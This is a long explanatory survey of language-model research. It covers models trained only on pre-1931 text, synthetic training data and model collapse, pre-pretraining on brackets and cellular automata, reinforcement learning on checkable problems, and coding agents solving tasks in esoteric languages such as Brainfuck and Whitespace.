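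It is still unclear whether a larger historical model would do much better. In April, Levine and colleagues planned to release a model comparable to GPT-3 that summer, and estimated they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described the 13-billion-parameter talkie as one of the largest historical models, and other researchers were testing that version.

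### Modern tests and old prose

Historical models may also score low on modern tests because of how the questions are worded. Luo and colleagues examined this with HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They first removed questions that needed knowledge from after 1800, leaving questions about activities like cooking and fishing, but this hardly changed the scores. They then used Claude to rewrite 2,048 of the remaining questions in the prose of the 1800s, so that baking cookies might become baking biscuits at the hearth.

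| Model | Training text | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Up to 2025 | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-2 XL | Up to 2019 | 48% | 41% |
| talkie | Up to 1930 | 51% | 52% |
| TypewriterLM | Up to 1913 | 36% | 40% |
| GPT-1900 | Up to 1900 | 32% | 36% |

The modern models got worse, two of the three historical models got better, and the third, talkie, changed too little to be significant. If Claude had simply made the questions harder or easier, all the models should have moved in the same direction. Few other tests separate familiarity from difficulty so well. Qwen3-4B still beat all the historical models on the old wording, so familiar prose didn't make up for their other weaknesses.

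*Chronologic* (2026) reported a similar result. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues wrote 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. The answer may be a missing phrase or sentence, a fact, an inference, or a passage that a particular kind of writer could have produced, such as an Indian historian in the 1920s. The researchers scored base models by whether they gave the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong ones. They also had models write answers, which Claude compared with the authentic ones.

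| Model | Method | Missing text | Period writing | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | Probability | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie's web twin, base | Probability | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| talkie, chat version | Own answers | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o | Own answers | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Own answers | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

When the models only had to assign probabilities, talkie scored about twice as high as its twin on missing text. Part of this advantage comes from style, since a model trained on web pages assigns low probability to authentic Victorian prose. When the models had to write, GPT-6 Astra was far ahead, even at imitating a given year. Its answers sounded about 4 years too modern on average, compared with about 13 for talkie.

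Recent commercial models have probably trained on many old books, so the nineteenth century is not out-of-distribution for them, but they are unlikely to have memorized these particular books. Underwood and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-5.4, passages with obscure names removed, and the models filled in none of the names correctly in 240 tries. The better explanation is that GPT-6 Astra is much more capable and has much better post-training. Training data that matches the test helps when everything else is equal, as with talkie and its twin, but a stronger model can more than make up for a worse match.

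### One model for each year of the web

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) studied much smaller time gaps than the one between 1930 and today. They used three collections of web pages, the longest covering 2013 to 2025, and trained a separate model on each year of each collection. Every model had 411 million parameters and was trained on 8.2 billion tokens. They then tested each model on text from every year in the same collection.

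Some years are easier to predict than others, so Thomas and colleagues compared each model with one trained on the test year itself. If L(s,t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t).$$

Suppose the 2015 model has a loss of 3.0 on text from 2015 and 2.9 on text from 2023, while the 2023 model has a loss of 2.8 on text from 2023. The 2015 model has a lower loss on the later text, but its excess loss there is 2.9 minus 2.8, or 0.1. The correction matters because later web pages in all three collections were easier to compress, which usually means they were easier to predict.

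In all three collections, excess loss relative to a model from the test year was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test. It grew faster when the model was older than the test text. For example, a model trained on 2015 text had a higher excess loss on 2023 text than a model trained on 2023 text had on 2015 text.

Thomas and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the direction of time. People in 2023 still wrote about the events of 2015, but nobody in 2015 could write about ChatGPT. The way the data were collected may also contribute. Each page is dated by the year in which a program called a crawler downloaded it, so the 2023 data could include pages from 2014 that were still online. The crawler also changed. In 2017, the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two, so some of the difference between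 early and late years has little to do with changes in what people wrote.

A higher loss also doesn't always mean lower accuracy on a task. Thomas and colleagues tested two GPT-5.6 models without tools or extended reasoning. The models were worse at predicting which works a scientific paper cited when the paper was newer, but better at answering questions about news articles when the articles were newer. The news questions stop in 2020, before the models' training ended, and there may be more text online about recent news. The age of a subject is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how much the training data contains about it.

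### Leaks, scanning errors and modern judges

Keeping later text out of a historical training set is difficult. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie names Franklin D. Roosevelt and lists several of his laws. It can also give details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had used a program to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but the program missed some.

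Wrong dates are a common cause of later text getting into the training data. An early version of TypewriterLM could explain the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which the library catalogue dated to 1789, the year its first volume appeared. In Liu's first attempt at a Chinese library, his program dated books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines, so it assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century.

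Leaks seem to be rare, at least for well-known events. Luo and colleagues asked the chat version of talkie about 1,025 events from after its cutoff, and it gave correct information beyond what was in the question for only 0.9% of them. However, it did so for only 53% of events from before the cutoff, so it may fail to reproduce some of the later facts that did leak. Leaks should make later events less surprising, so the measured rise in surprise is, if anything, too small. They may also help explain why talkie's surprise rose most for events from the 1950s and 1960s, not for those immediately after 1930.

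Scanning errors have the opposite effect and make historical models worse at everything. No digital text exists from 1930, so software has to convert scanned pages into characters, and it often produces gibberish. Levine and colleagues trained models on machine-scanned and human-typed versions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computing, training on the scanned versions was only 30% as efficient as training on the typed ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer scanning software based on AI makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into old documents.

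The web twin's training text had no such errors, so some of talkie's disadvantage on knowledge and Python may come from bad scans rather than from the missing century of text. Researchers could test this by adding the same kinds of error to the twin's web pages and retraining it.

The small amount of text also matters. Luo and colleagues had to train on their 54 billion tokens about two and a half times, and nearly 98% of those tokens came from books in Harvard's library. Comparing talkie with its twin largely avoids this problem because both got the same amount of training, but comparisons with commercial models don't.

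A historical model needs post-training before people can talk to it, and no chatbot conversations exist from 1930. Levine and colleagues first turned old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias into questions and answers. They then used Claude to judge talkie's responses and to generate practice conversations with it. After this process, an earlier, smaller version wrote in lists like a modern web article. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule: their model's example answers could contain only words from an old source passage and a short list of function words, though they still used Claude to write some of the questions.

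Post-training can change the results considerably. After it, talkie could give the right year and some further information for 35% of pre-1931 events, up from 3%. Most of this increase probably came from the chat version learning to answer questions, but it could also have learned facts from Claude. The rise in surprise after 1930 was almost the same before and after post-training, so modern judges can't explain it.

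### Deriving general relativity from a 1911 library

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the much harder test of training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing more generally whether AI can rediscover known breakthroughs. Using several discoveries would make it harder to succeed by luck.

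The AI researcher Michael Hla has already tried something similar with a model trained on text from before 1900. According to Zhang Jiaxin's Chinese newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张佳欣, 2026), Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Hla also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, an important step towards general relativity. The model usually failed, and mostly imitated the style of old physics texts.

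This is very weak evidence about what a stronger model could do. Luo and colleagues tested Hla's GPT-1900 on a set of harder school science questions, and it scored 24%, when guessing would give about 25%, so there was little reason to expect it to discover general relativity.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models would fail for a deeper reason. Einstein had very little experimental data to work from, and the basic assumptions of his theory didn't follow from what physicists already knew. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly work out the consequences of those assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of proposing them. But scarce data doesn't rule out a search through possible theories. A new theory of gravity had to agree with special relativity, and with Newton's theory for weak gravity and slow objects, which excludes many candidates. Whether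 a model could find the right one is an empirical question, and no historical model is yet good enough to test this.

A fair test would need training text with far fewer leaked later documents than any collection so far. A few leaks hardly affect an average over thousands of events, but a single later encyclopedia article could reveal general relativity to the model. The text would also need to include other languages, since talkie's is mostly English and much of the relevant physics was written in German. The model would have to become good at mathematics and physics without learning from the answers or judgments of modern models, for example by practising on problems that a program can check.

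The prompt and the grading could also give away the answer. Hla's lift example supplied one of Einstein's central ideas. If a model produced 10,000 theories and a modern physicist picked out the right one, the physicist would have solved an important part of the problem. The model should have to choose its best theory using evidence from before 1911. It could test its theories against the orbit of Mercury, which turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers already knew about this discrepancy, and general relativity explains it.

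Researchers should also train the same kind of model on a library of text up to 1930, which would contain many explanations of general relativity. If that model couldn't state the theory or use it to calculate Mercury's orbit, a failure by the model trained on the 1911 library would show only that this kind of model was too weak for the test.

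## Training on material no person wrote

A model trained only on text written up to 1911 still learns everything from human writing. To find out whether models need human writing at all, researchers have to train them on something else, such as text generated by other models, strings of brackets or problems whose answers a program can check.

### Text written by other models

Commercial developers already train models on a great deal of machine-written text. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) reports that virtually all leading models now use it, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) notes that OpenAI presented it as a key innovation in GPT-5. A common method is to have a model rewrite web pages, for example as textbook passages or as questions and answers.

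*It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs, describes small models trained only on text written by other models. That text was based mainly on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote questions about each passage, and another fine-tuned model wrote the reasoning and the answers. This turned about 80 million tokens of source text into nearly 80 billion. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything. The models had no separate post-training. They trained on 80 to 700 times fewer tokens than Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size, and scored 4.7 percentage points below it on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below it on open-ended ones.

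The PleIAs team also trained a model of the same 600-million-parameter design on English Wikipedia itself. Even after some post-training, it scored at least 16 points lower on multiple-choice tests than the model trained on rewritten text. The rewriting therefore added something the articles lacked, which must have come from Gemma and the other models that did the rewriting. Those models had been trained on an enormous amount of human text.

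This material still derives indirectly from human writing, since the facts came from Wikipedia and the ways of asking, explaining and reasoning came from the other models' training data. The PleIAs models were weak on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, as the coverage version of the dependence claim would predict for such a small set of sources. Some developers make the dependence explicit. For example, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a method that rewards the model writing the text for staying faithful to a human document.

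### How rare cases disappear

Machine-written text can also lack features of human text. When models write conversations between children and adults, the vocabulary is about right, but the sentences are much tidier than real speech, which is full of fragments.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that when each model trains on the output of the one before, the models gradually lose information about the original data. This process is known as model collapse.

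Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, of which 900 are about football and the other 100 each cover a different rare subject. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 1,000 new documents, on which the next model trains. The chance that a given rare subject gets no document at all is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.37,$$

and a subject with no document is gone for good. On average, about 37 of the 100 rare subjects disappear in the first generation, 73 within five generations and 84 within ten. But rare subjects still fill about 10% of the corpus on average, because the surviving ones now have several documents each. Someone who only checked how much of the corpus was about football would notice nothing wrong.

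The simplest remedy is to keep the 1,000 human documents in every training set, so that each rare subject always has at least one document. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but that keeping enough real data can prevent it.

Researchers agree less about whether mixing real and synthetic text removes the harm completely. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that collapse persists even in mixtures. Part of the disagreement is probably about what "collapse" means, since a model can stop getting worse from one generation to the next and still be worse than one trained only on real text. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found something like this in small language models. Mixing in synthetic text throughout training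 left a lasting error, while training on synthetic text first and real text afterwards could reduce that error.

Developers can also filter the output. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), a model was trained repeatedly on its own mathematical solutions after another model had selected the good ones. When each round used the same number of solutions, performance first improved and then declined. Increasing the number each round made decline less likely. A filter can remove mistakes, but it can't restore a rare subject that no longer appears in any document. Filtering helps most when it uses information the model lacks, such as the result of running the code it wrote.

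### Brackets and cellular automata before text

Other training material is not derived from human writing, even indirectly. Several groups have briefly trained models on such material before ordinary pretraining, a stage they call pre-pretraining.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used strings of brackets. Every opening bracket has a closing one somewhere after it, but pairs may cross, as in "([)]". To measure the benefit, they compare how much training two models need to reach the same loss. If one needs 10,000 steps of English and the other needs 500 steps of brackets followed by 6,000 of English, the saving is

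$$1-\frac{6{,}000+500}{10{,}000}=35\%.$$

For a model with a billion parameters, the saving was 33% of about 1.6 billion tokens. Training on random strings made the model worse, so the benefit came from the brackets' structure and not just from extra training.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on sequences of 12-by-12 grids, with each cell in one of ten states. A tiny neural network with random weights sets each cell's next state from its neighbours. Every sequence follows a different rule, so a model must infer the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. After only 164 million tokens of grids, models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to predict web text, mathematics and code 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as models without this training, and their final perplexity was typically 4–6% lower.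 A 6% reduction is only about 0.09 bits per token, and the gains on reasoning tests were mostly modest. With 32 attempts per problem, a model trained on the grids solved 37.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 36.6% for a model that was not.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used material generated by simple procedures, such as sorting a list or removing duplicates. This material made up 0.1–0.3% of the training tokens in the main experiments. Models trained on it could reach the same loss with 55% of the ordinary text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics they would otherwise need.

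The best explanation for why training on brackets helps with English is that it teaches a model to look things up earlier in a sequence, because the model has to find the opening bracket that still needs closing. After training on brackets, small models in Jiang and colleagues' study found the right item in a list of 30 pairs 98% of the time, up from 10%. Lee and colleagues found that most of the benefit disappeared when they reset the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that let it draw on earlier tokens.

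Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, traced a similar benefit to one mechanism, an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. They trained a model on ordinary language, then erased everything tied to particular words and trained it again. Early in this second training, the model had a large advantage over one that started from random weights. A hand-built circuit that contained no information about any language gave a model with random weights the same advantage. The benefit can vanish with longer training, presumably because the model eventually learns the same mechanism from ordinary text.

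### How much text this really saves

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the savings in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and got a similar result, a 5.4% lower perplexity. They then shrank the random initial values of the token embeddings. This change alone improved the model trained without automata by 9.0%, and the advantage of training on automata disappeared.

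They also gave both methods the same total amount of computing. Models that used part of it on brackets or automata never predicted text better than models that used all of it on text, even when there were only 100 million tokens of text and the models trained on them repeatedly. Adding the synthetic stage to the full text training helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the advantage was gone by a billion.

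Lee and colleagues reported that training on data generated by automata helped more than training on ten times as many tokens of additional text, but their comparison probably understates the value of the text. They trained on the additional text in a separate stage and then restarted the optimizer, and Stern and colleagues found that such a restart made a model trained only on text worse.

The most favourable evidence comes from larger models. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on as many as 100 billion tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model trained first on brackets averaged 62.3 on a set of ten tests after 63 billion tokens of text. A model of the same size trained without brackets averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. The brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens and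 took about 1% of the computing. They improved the models' ability to repeat a list from earlier in a text much more reliably than they improved the models' grammar.

Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the starting weights, so the objection from Stern and colleagues may apply to their results too. The average gain was only 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters. Scores also depended heavily on the choice of material. Removing duplicates, which had helped in Jiang and colleagues' study, lowered average scores by 7.2 points. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026) found that training on music and automata improved text prediction but didn't consistently improve results on language tests, and that more language data worked better than either.

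So a small amount of meaningless material can probably replace some text, mostly when text is scarce, though all of these models still learned English from text that people wrote.

### A model that had read nothing

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model with 300 million parameters on 150 billion bytes of generated data, none of it text. The data came from small random networks, each with 8 to 32 nodes that influence one another through random formulas. At each step, the nodes update and the network produces one byte. Every training sequence came from a new network, so the model could predict later bytes only by working out how that network behaved.

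The researchers then gave the model Wikipedia articles in six languages as a prompt, with its weights fixed. A model that treats every possible byte as equally likely needs 8 bits to encode each byte. After a million bytes, or about 200,000 words of English, the researchers' model needed between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. On program code it averaged 1.54 bits per byte, compared with 1.82 for PPMd, a strong general-purpose compression program.

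The model also learned some arithmetic from examples in the prompt, including how to count. After 8,192 examples, it correctly picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97% of the time when one was half the other, and 68% of the time when they differed by only a fifteenth. People also find close numbers harder to compare.

This is strong evidence that in-context learning doesn't require pretraining on human text. But the model learned everything it knew about English after a million bytes from the human writing in its prompt. Human text also affected the training indirectly, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the generator's settings by how well the resulting model predicted natural language. The model still predicted Wikipedia text less well than modern language models do, and predicting the next byte is much easier than answering a question about a Wikipedia article.

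### Practice with checkable answers

Another way to train a model without human examples is to have it practise on problems and reward it for correct answers. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual loop. A program picks a problem, the model writes several solutions, and a checker gives each one a 1 if correct and a 0 if not. The optimizer then makes the correct solutions more probable and the incorrect ones less so.

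Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. A common method subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each attempt's reward. The correct attempts then count for +0.75 and the wrong ones for −0.25. If all eight are wrong, they all count for zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is the most famous example of learning by practice. It started with random moves and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It beat the strongest programs of the time in all three. Even two players who move at random eventually finish a game, so AlphaZero's first games already gave it results to learn from.

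A language model with random weights would almost never produce a correct answer. If it chooses each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, its chance of writing a particular ten-token answer is about one in 10⁴⁷. Pretraining on human text solves this problem, because a pretrained model's attempts are at least plausible and some are correct.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) comes closest to applying AlphaZero's method to language models. The model writes its own practice problems as short programs, and a computer runs each program to check that it works and find the correct output. For example, a program might reverse a list and add 1 to each number, which turns 1, 2, 3 into 4, 3, 2. The model may have to predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. The computer can check all of these answers,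 so nobody has to write problems or solutions.

The "zero" in the title refers only to these practice data. The method starts from a pretrained base model, which can already program because it was trained on code that people wrote. *Absolute Zero* therefore shows how a model can improve without further human examples, but it doesn't show that a model could be trained without any from the start.

### Whether practice adds abilities or only makes them reliable

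If practice only makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce, pretraining still limits what the model can do. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

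$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After practice, its chance rises to 95% on 60 of them and falls to zero on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 57% |
| 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 100 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it gets enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found that the range of problems a model could solve often narrowed as training went on. The base models already sometimes produced the solutions that the trained models gave. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

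Results at high values of k need careful interpretation because a model can be right by luck. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, as in a well-known American mathematics competition, 256 random guesses have a 23% chance of including the right answer. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would rule out lucky guesses, but it is much more work.

One reply is that these experiments stopped too early. *ProRL*, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on many kinds of problem. Afterwards, the model could solve some puzzles that it had failed in every earlier attempt. But it had already learned from solutions by a much larger reasoning model, so it didn't start from pretraining alone.

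In another reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a curriculum of suitably ordered problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The controlled study of training stages is consistent with this, since practice on problems slightly harder than those its models had mastered also helped with harder ones.

The string-shortening experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues is still the clearest evidence for new abilities, because they generated all of the training data and nobody could have included the shortcuts in it beforehand.

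A base model's abilities therefore probably do not set a strict limit on what practice can achieve. The limit is also meaningless in one sense, because a correct proof that the base model has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing is "already in" the model, but nobody would ever find it there. Yue and colleagues' result is better understood as a description of common training methods in early 2025, which often made models' answers more reliable but less varied.

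This dispute is about the base model and only indirectly about human writing. Even if practice adds new abilities, nearly all the large models in these studies first learned to read, calculate and program from human text.

### Discovering zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether a model could go beyond its training data in a very simple case. They trained models on 10,000 sums with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. None contained zero as a number or had zero as the answer, so the digit 0 appeared only at the end of answers like 10 and 20. The models then had to solve problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

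The researchers first trained some of the models on English web text with sums and mathematical symbols removed, and started others from random weights. The main models had 124 million parameters, the same as a small version of GPT-2, and none of them worked out zero on their own. Two existing models with about a billion parameters did no better.

The models did learn to handle zero from examples. The model with language pretraining solved more than 60% of the test problems when 64 of the 10,000 training problems contained zero, and more than 90% when 1,024 did. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples than the model without language pretraining to reach the same accuracy.

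The failure is weaker evidence for a general limit than it may seem. In training, 0 always came directly after another digit, which was evidence that it could never be an answer by itself. The models also had to answer without a chain of thought. Leaving out other digits was less harmful, but the models also had trouble with 9. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0 and 7. Zeng and colleagues suggest that middle digits are easier because the model can infer their meaning from neighbours on both sides.

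It is also unclear what the English text contributed. The researchers turned most numerals into words instead of deleting them, so the text could still include the word "zero", and they kept common dates and times. Perhaps the model connected the digit with words like "nothing". But bracket strings and cellular automata, which contain no words, also helped small models with recall and arithmetic in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, so the English may have helped for reasons other than its meaning. Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the study with a model that first trains on brackets.

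### What models can do without human writing

Neural networks have learned to play board games at a superhuman level without human games or text. They have also learned to pick up patterns from a prompt, retrieve earlier items, do simple sums and find shortcuts in artificial puzzles. These results refute the strongest form of the origin claim, that such abilities can only come from human writing. In Zeng and colleagues' study, even the model trained on no English learned to use zero, though it needed about twice as many examples.

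Nobody has yet shown that a model can learn to hold a conversation, write software from a description or do research mathematics without training on human text or on the output of a model that was trained on it. Conversation and factual knowledge require information that a model has to get from people or from observing the world, because practice with brackets can't teach it what "dog" means or when a village church got its tower.

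A computer can check whether a program runs correctly or a proof is valid, so a model could in principle learn programming and mathematics from practice alone, as AlphaZero learned chess. The obstacle is getting the first few successes, which models can now do because they have trained on human text. It is still unknown whether a long series of exercises, starting with ones easy enough to solve by chance, could replace that text.

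## Unfamiliar programming languages and games with unstated rules

People often have to learn things that hardly anyone has written about, such as a company's own software or a game a friend has just invented, by reading any instructions and trying things out. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this too, using obscure programming languages that come with a manual and games that come with no instructions. The best scores on both rose from close to zero to nearly perfect during 2026. Better models explain part of the rise, but the tools and memory that researchers gave the models also raised scores greatly.

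### Eighty problems in five strange languages

Programmers invented the five rare languages in EsoLang-Bench mostly as challenges or jokes. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single character. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count as code. Unlambda has no variables, only functions that act on other functions, and a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public GitHub repositories for Python, while the counts for the five languages ranged from 2,028 for Brainfuck down to 11 for Shakespeare.

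One of the easiest problems is to read two whole numbers and print their sum. A model's first attempt in Brainfuck was

```
,>,[<+>-]<.
```

A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. The comma reads one character into the current cell, and > moves one cell to the right, where the next comma reads another character. The part in square brackets repeats until the second cell holds 0. Each pass moves left, adds 1, moves right and subtracts 1, so the full loop adds the second cell's number to the first. The program then moves left and prints the result.

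The program adds two cells correctly, but it doesn't solve the problem. Given "5 7", it reads the 5 as its character code, 53, and the space as 32. It adds them and prints character 85, a capital U. A correct program has to recognize spaces and minus signs, turn characters into digits, carry, and print the answer one digit at a time. It also has to work for 999 + 1, although no cell can hold a number that large.

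The 80 problems are split evenly across four levels of difficulty, and the models solved none above the easiest level in any of the rare languages. GPT-5.4's best score was 11.2%, from solving nine easy problems in Befunge-98. No model solved any problems in Whitespace. Adding three solved programs to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Extra attempts didn't help much either. With eight tries per problem instead of one, GPT-5.4 went from 5% to 8.8% in Befunge-98 and stayed at zero in three of the languages.

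### Rare or just awkward?

Sharma and Chopra think the models score so low mainly because they were trained on so little of these languages. They point out that models solve olympiad mathematics problems and write good code in moderately common languages such as Rust, so difficulty alone doesn't usually reduce scores to single digits. The kind of error also changed with rarity. GPT-5.4's programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 mostly followed the rules of the language but often did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70–100% of its programs broke the rules and wouldn't run.

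The olympiad comparison is weak, because a hard proof and a fiddly program are difficult in different ways. The scores also don't rise with the number of repositories. The models did best in Befunge-98, which has only 86, fewer than Whitespace (125) and far fewer than Brainfuck. A likely reason is that Befunge-98 has commands for reading and printing whole numbers, while Brainfuck programs have to read and print them character by character.

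The models may have scored zero on Whitespace more because of their writing habits than because of a poor grasp of the language. Even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks, they added visible text, such as an English introduction. Sharma and Chopra report that their interpreter rejected these programs, although they describe Whitespace as ignoring visible characters. Even if the interpreter had ignored those characters, the programs might still have failed, because the spaces in the English sentences would count as code.

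One of the researchers correctly solved most of the problems in all five languages, using the documentation the models got and an interpreter to test the solutions, which shows that the documentation is sufficient. But the study has no scores for ordinary programmers, who might also find Brainfuck much harder than Python however many examples they had seen. Sharma and Chopra accept that proving the cause would take an experiment that varies how much of an invented language a model sees in training while keeping the complexity of its syntax constant.

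### The same model with files and an interpreter

A second study by the same group, in June 2026, had very different results. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the 80 problems to six coding agents, which are models inside software that lets them edit files, run commands and decide what to do next. The study used four of the languages and left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

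The agents could test their programs on their own inputs as often as they liked. They could submit up to three solutions to each problem, and after each submission they learned only how many of six hidden tests it had passed. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one session and could reuse its earlier files. The table shows how many problems each agent solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
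|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 79 | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 56 | 64 | 12 | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71 | 17 | 11 | 5 | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 11.3% |

The same model, GPT-5.4, had scored at most 11.2% in the first study, so it could do more than those scores showed. In two repeat sessions, no agent's score in any language changed by more than two problems.

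These scores suggest that a language's rarity matters less than how awkward it is to program in. Whitespace, which every model had failed at in the first study, was now the easiest language, or tied for easiest, for all six agents. Five of the six also did better in Shakespeare than in Brainfuck, even though Brainfuck has nearly 200 times as many repositories.

Performance in familiar languages predicted these results poorly. Kimi K2.5 scores 76.8% and Opus 4.6 scores 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bugs in Python projects. In the rare languages, Kimi K2.5 averaged 11% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%.

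### Writing Python that writes Brainfuck

The strongest agents mostly avoided writing Brainfuck by hand. Opus 4.6 wrote its first three programs by hand, and none was longer than 115 characters. Its 1,884-character handwritten program for adding two numbers failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed all six tests.

The Python program keeps track of details that are easy to lose in Brainfuck. If the agent wants to go from cell 3 to cell 12, it calls a function that writes nine > signs. It can give cells names, such as "carry", and have the program store their positions. It can also give every decimal digit its own cell, which lets it compute sums like 999 + 1. When a test fails, the agent corrects the Python and regenerates the Brainfuck. It can reuse the functions for the next problem.

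Writing 24,500 characters directly would be very risky, because small errors add up in a long answer. The Python version is much shorter, and its functions can be reused reliably once they work. Sharma and colleagues call this approach metaprogramming, and their instructions to the agents didn't suggest it.

To find out how much it mattered, the researchers forbade it. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 dropped from 64 problems solved to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. But the researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' general command line, which also lets them do other things, such as run many tests with a script. Losing those other uses may explain some of the drop.

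The two studies together give a rough idea of what each kind of help contributed. The table follows GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck.

| What GPT-5.4 had | Problems solved, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 2 |
| Documentation and three solved programs | 2 |
| Documentation and up to five rounds of error messages | 5 |
| Files and repeated testing, but no generated code | 29 |
| Files, repeated testing and generated code | 79 |

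The rows differ in more than one way, so comparisons between them are approximate. Detailed feedback clearly wasn't enough, because the error messages in the first study included the expected output of every test, which the agents in the second study never saw. More chances to test, and a place to keep notes and files, probably account for most of the increase from 5 to 29. Generated code accounts for most of the increase from 29 to 79.

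Other agents benefited much less from the same feedback. Extra tests help an agent only if it can work out from a failure what to change. When Sharma and colleagues limited how often the agents could test each program, Opus 4.6 did better with a higher limit, but Haiku 4.5 solved hardly anything even with no limit.

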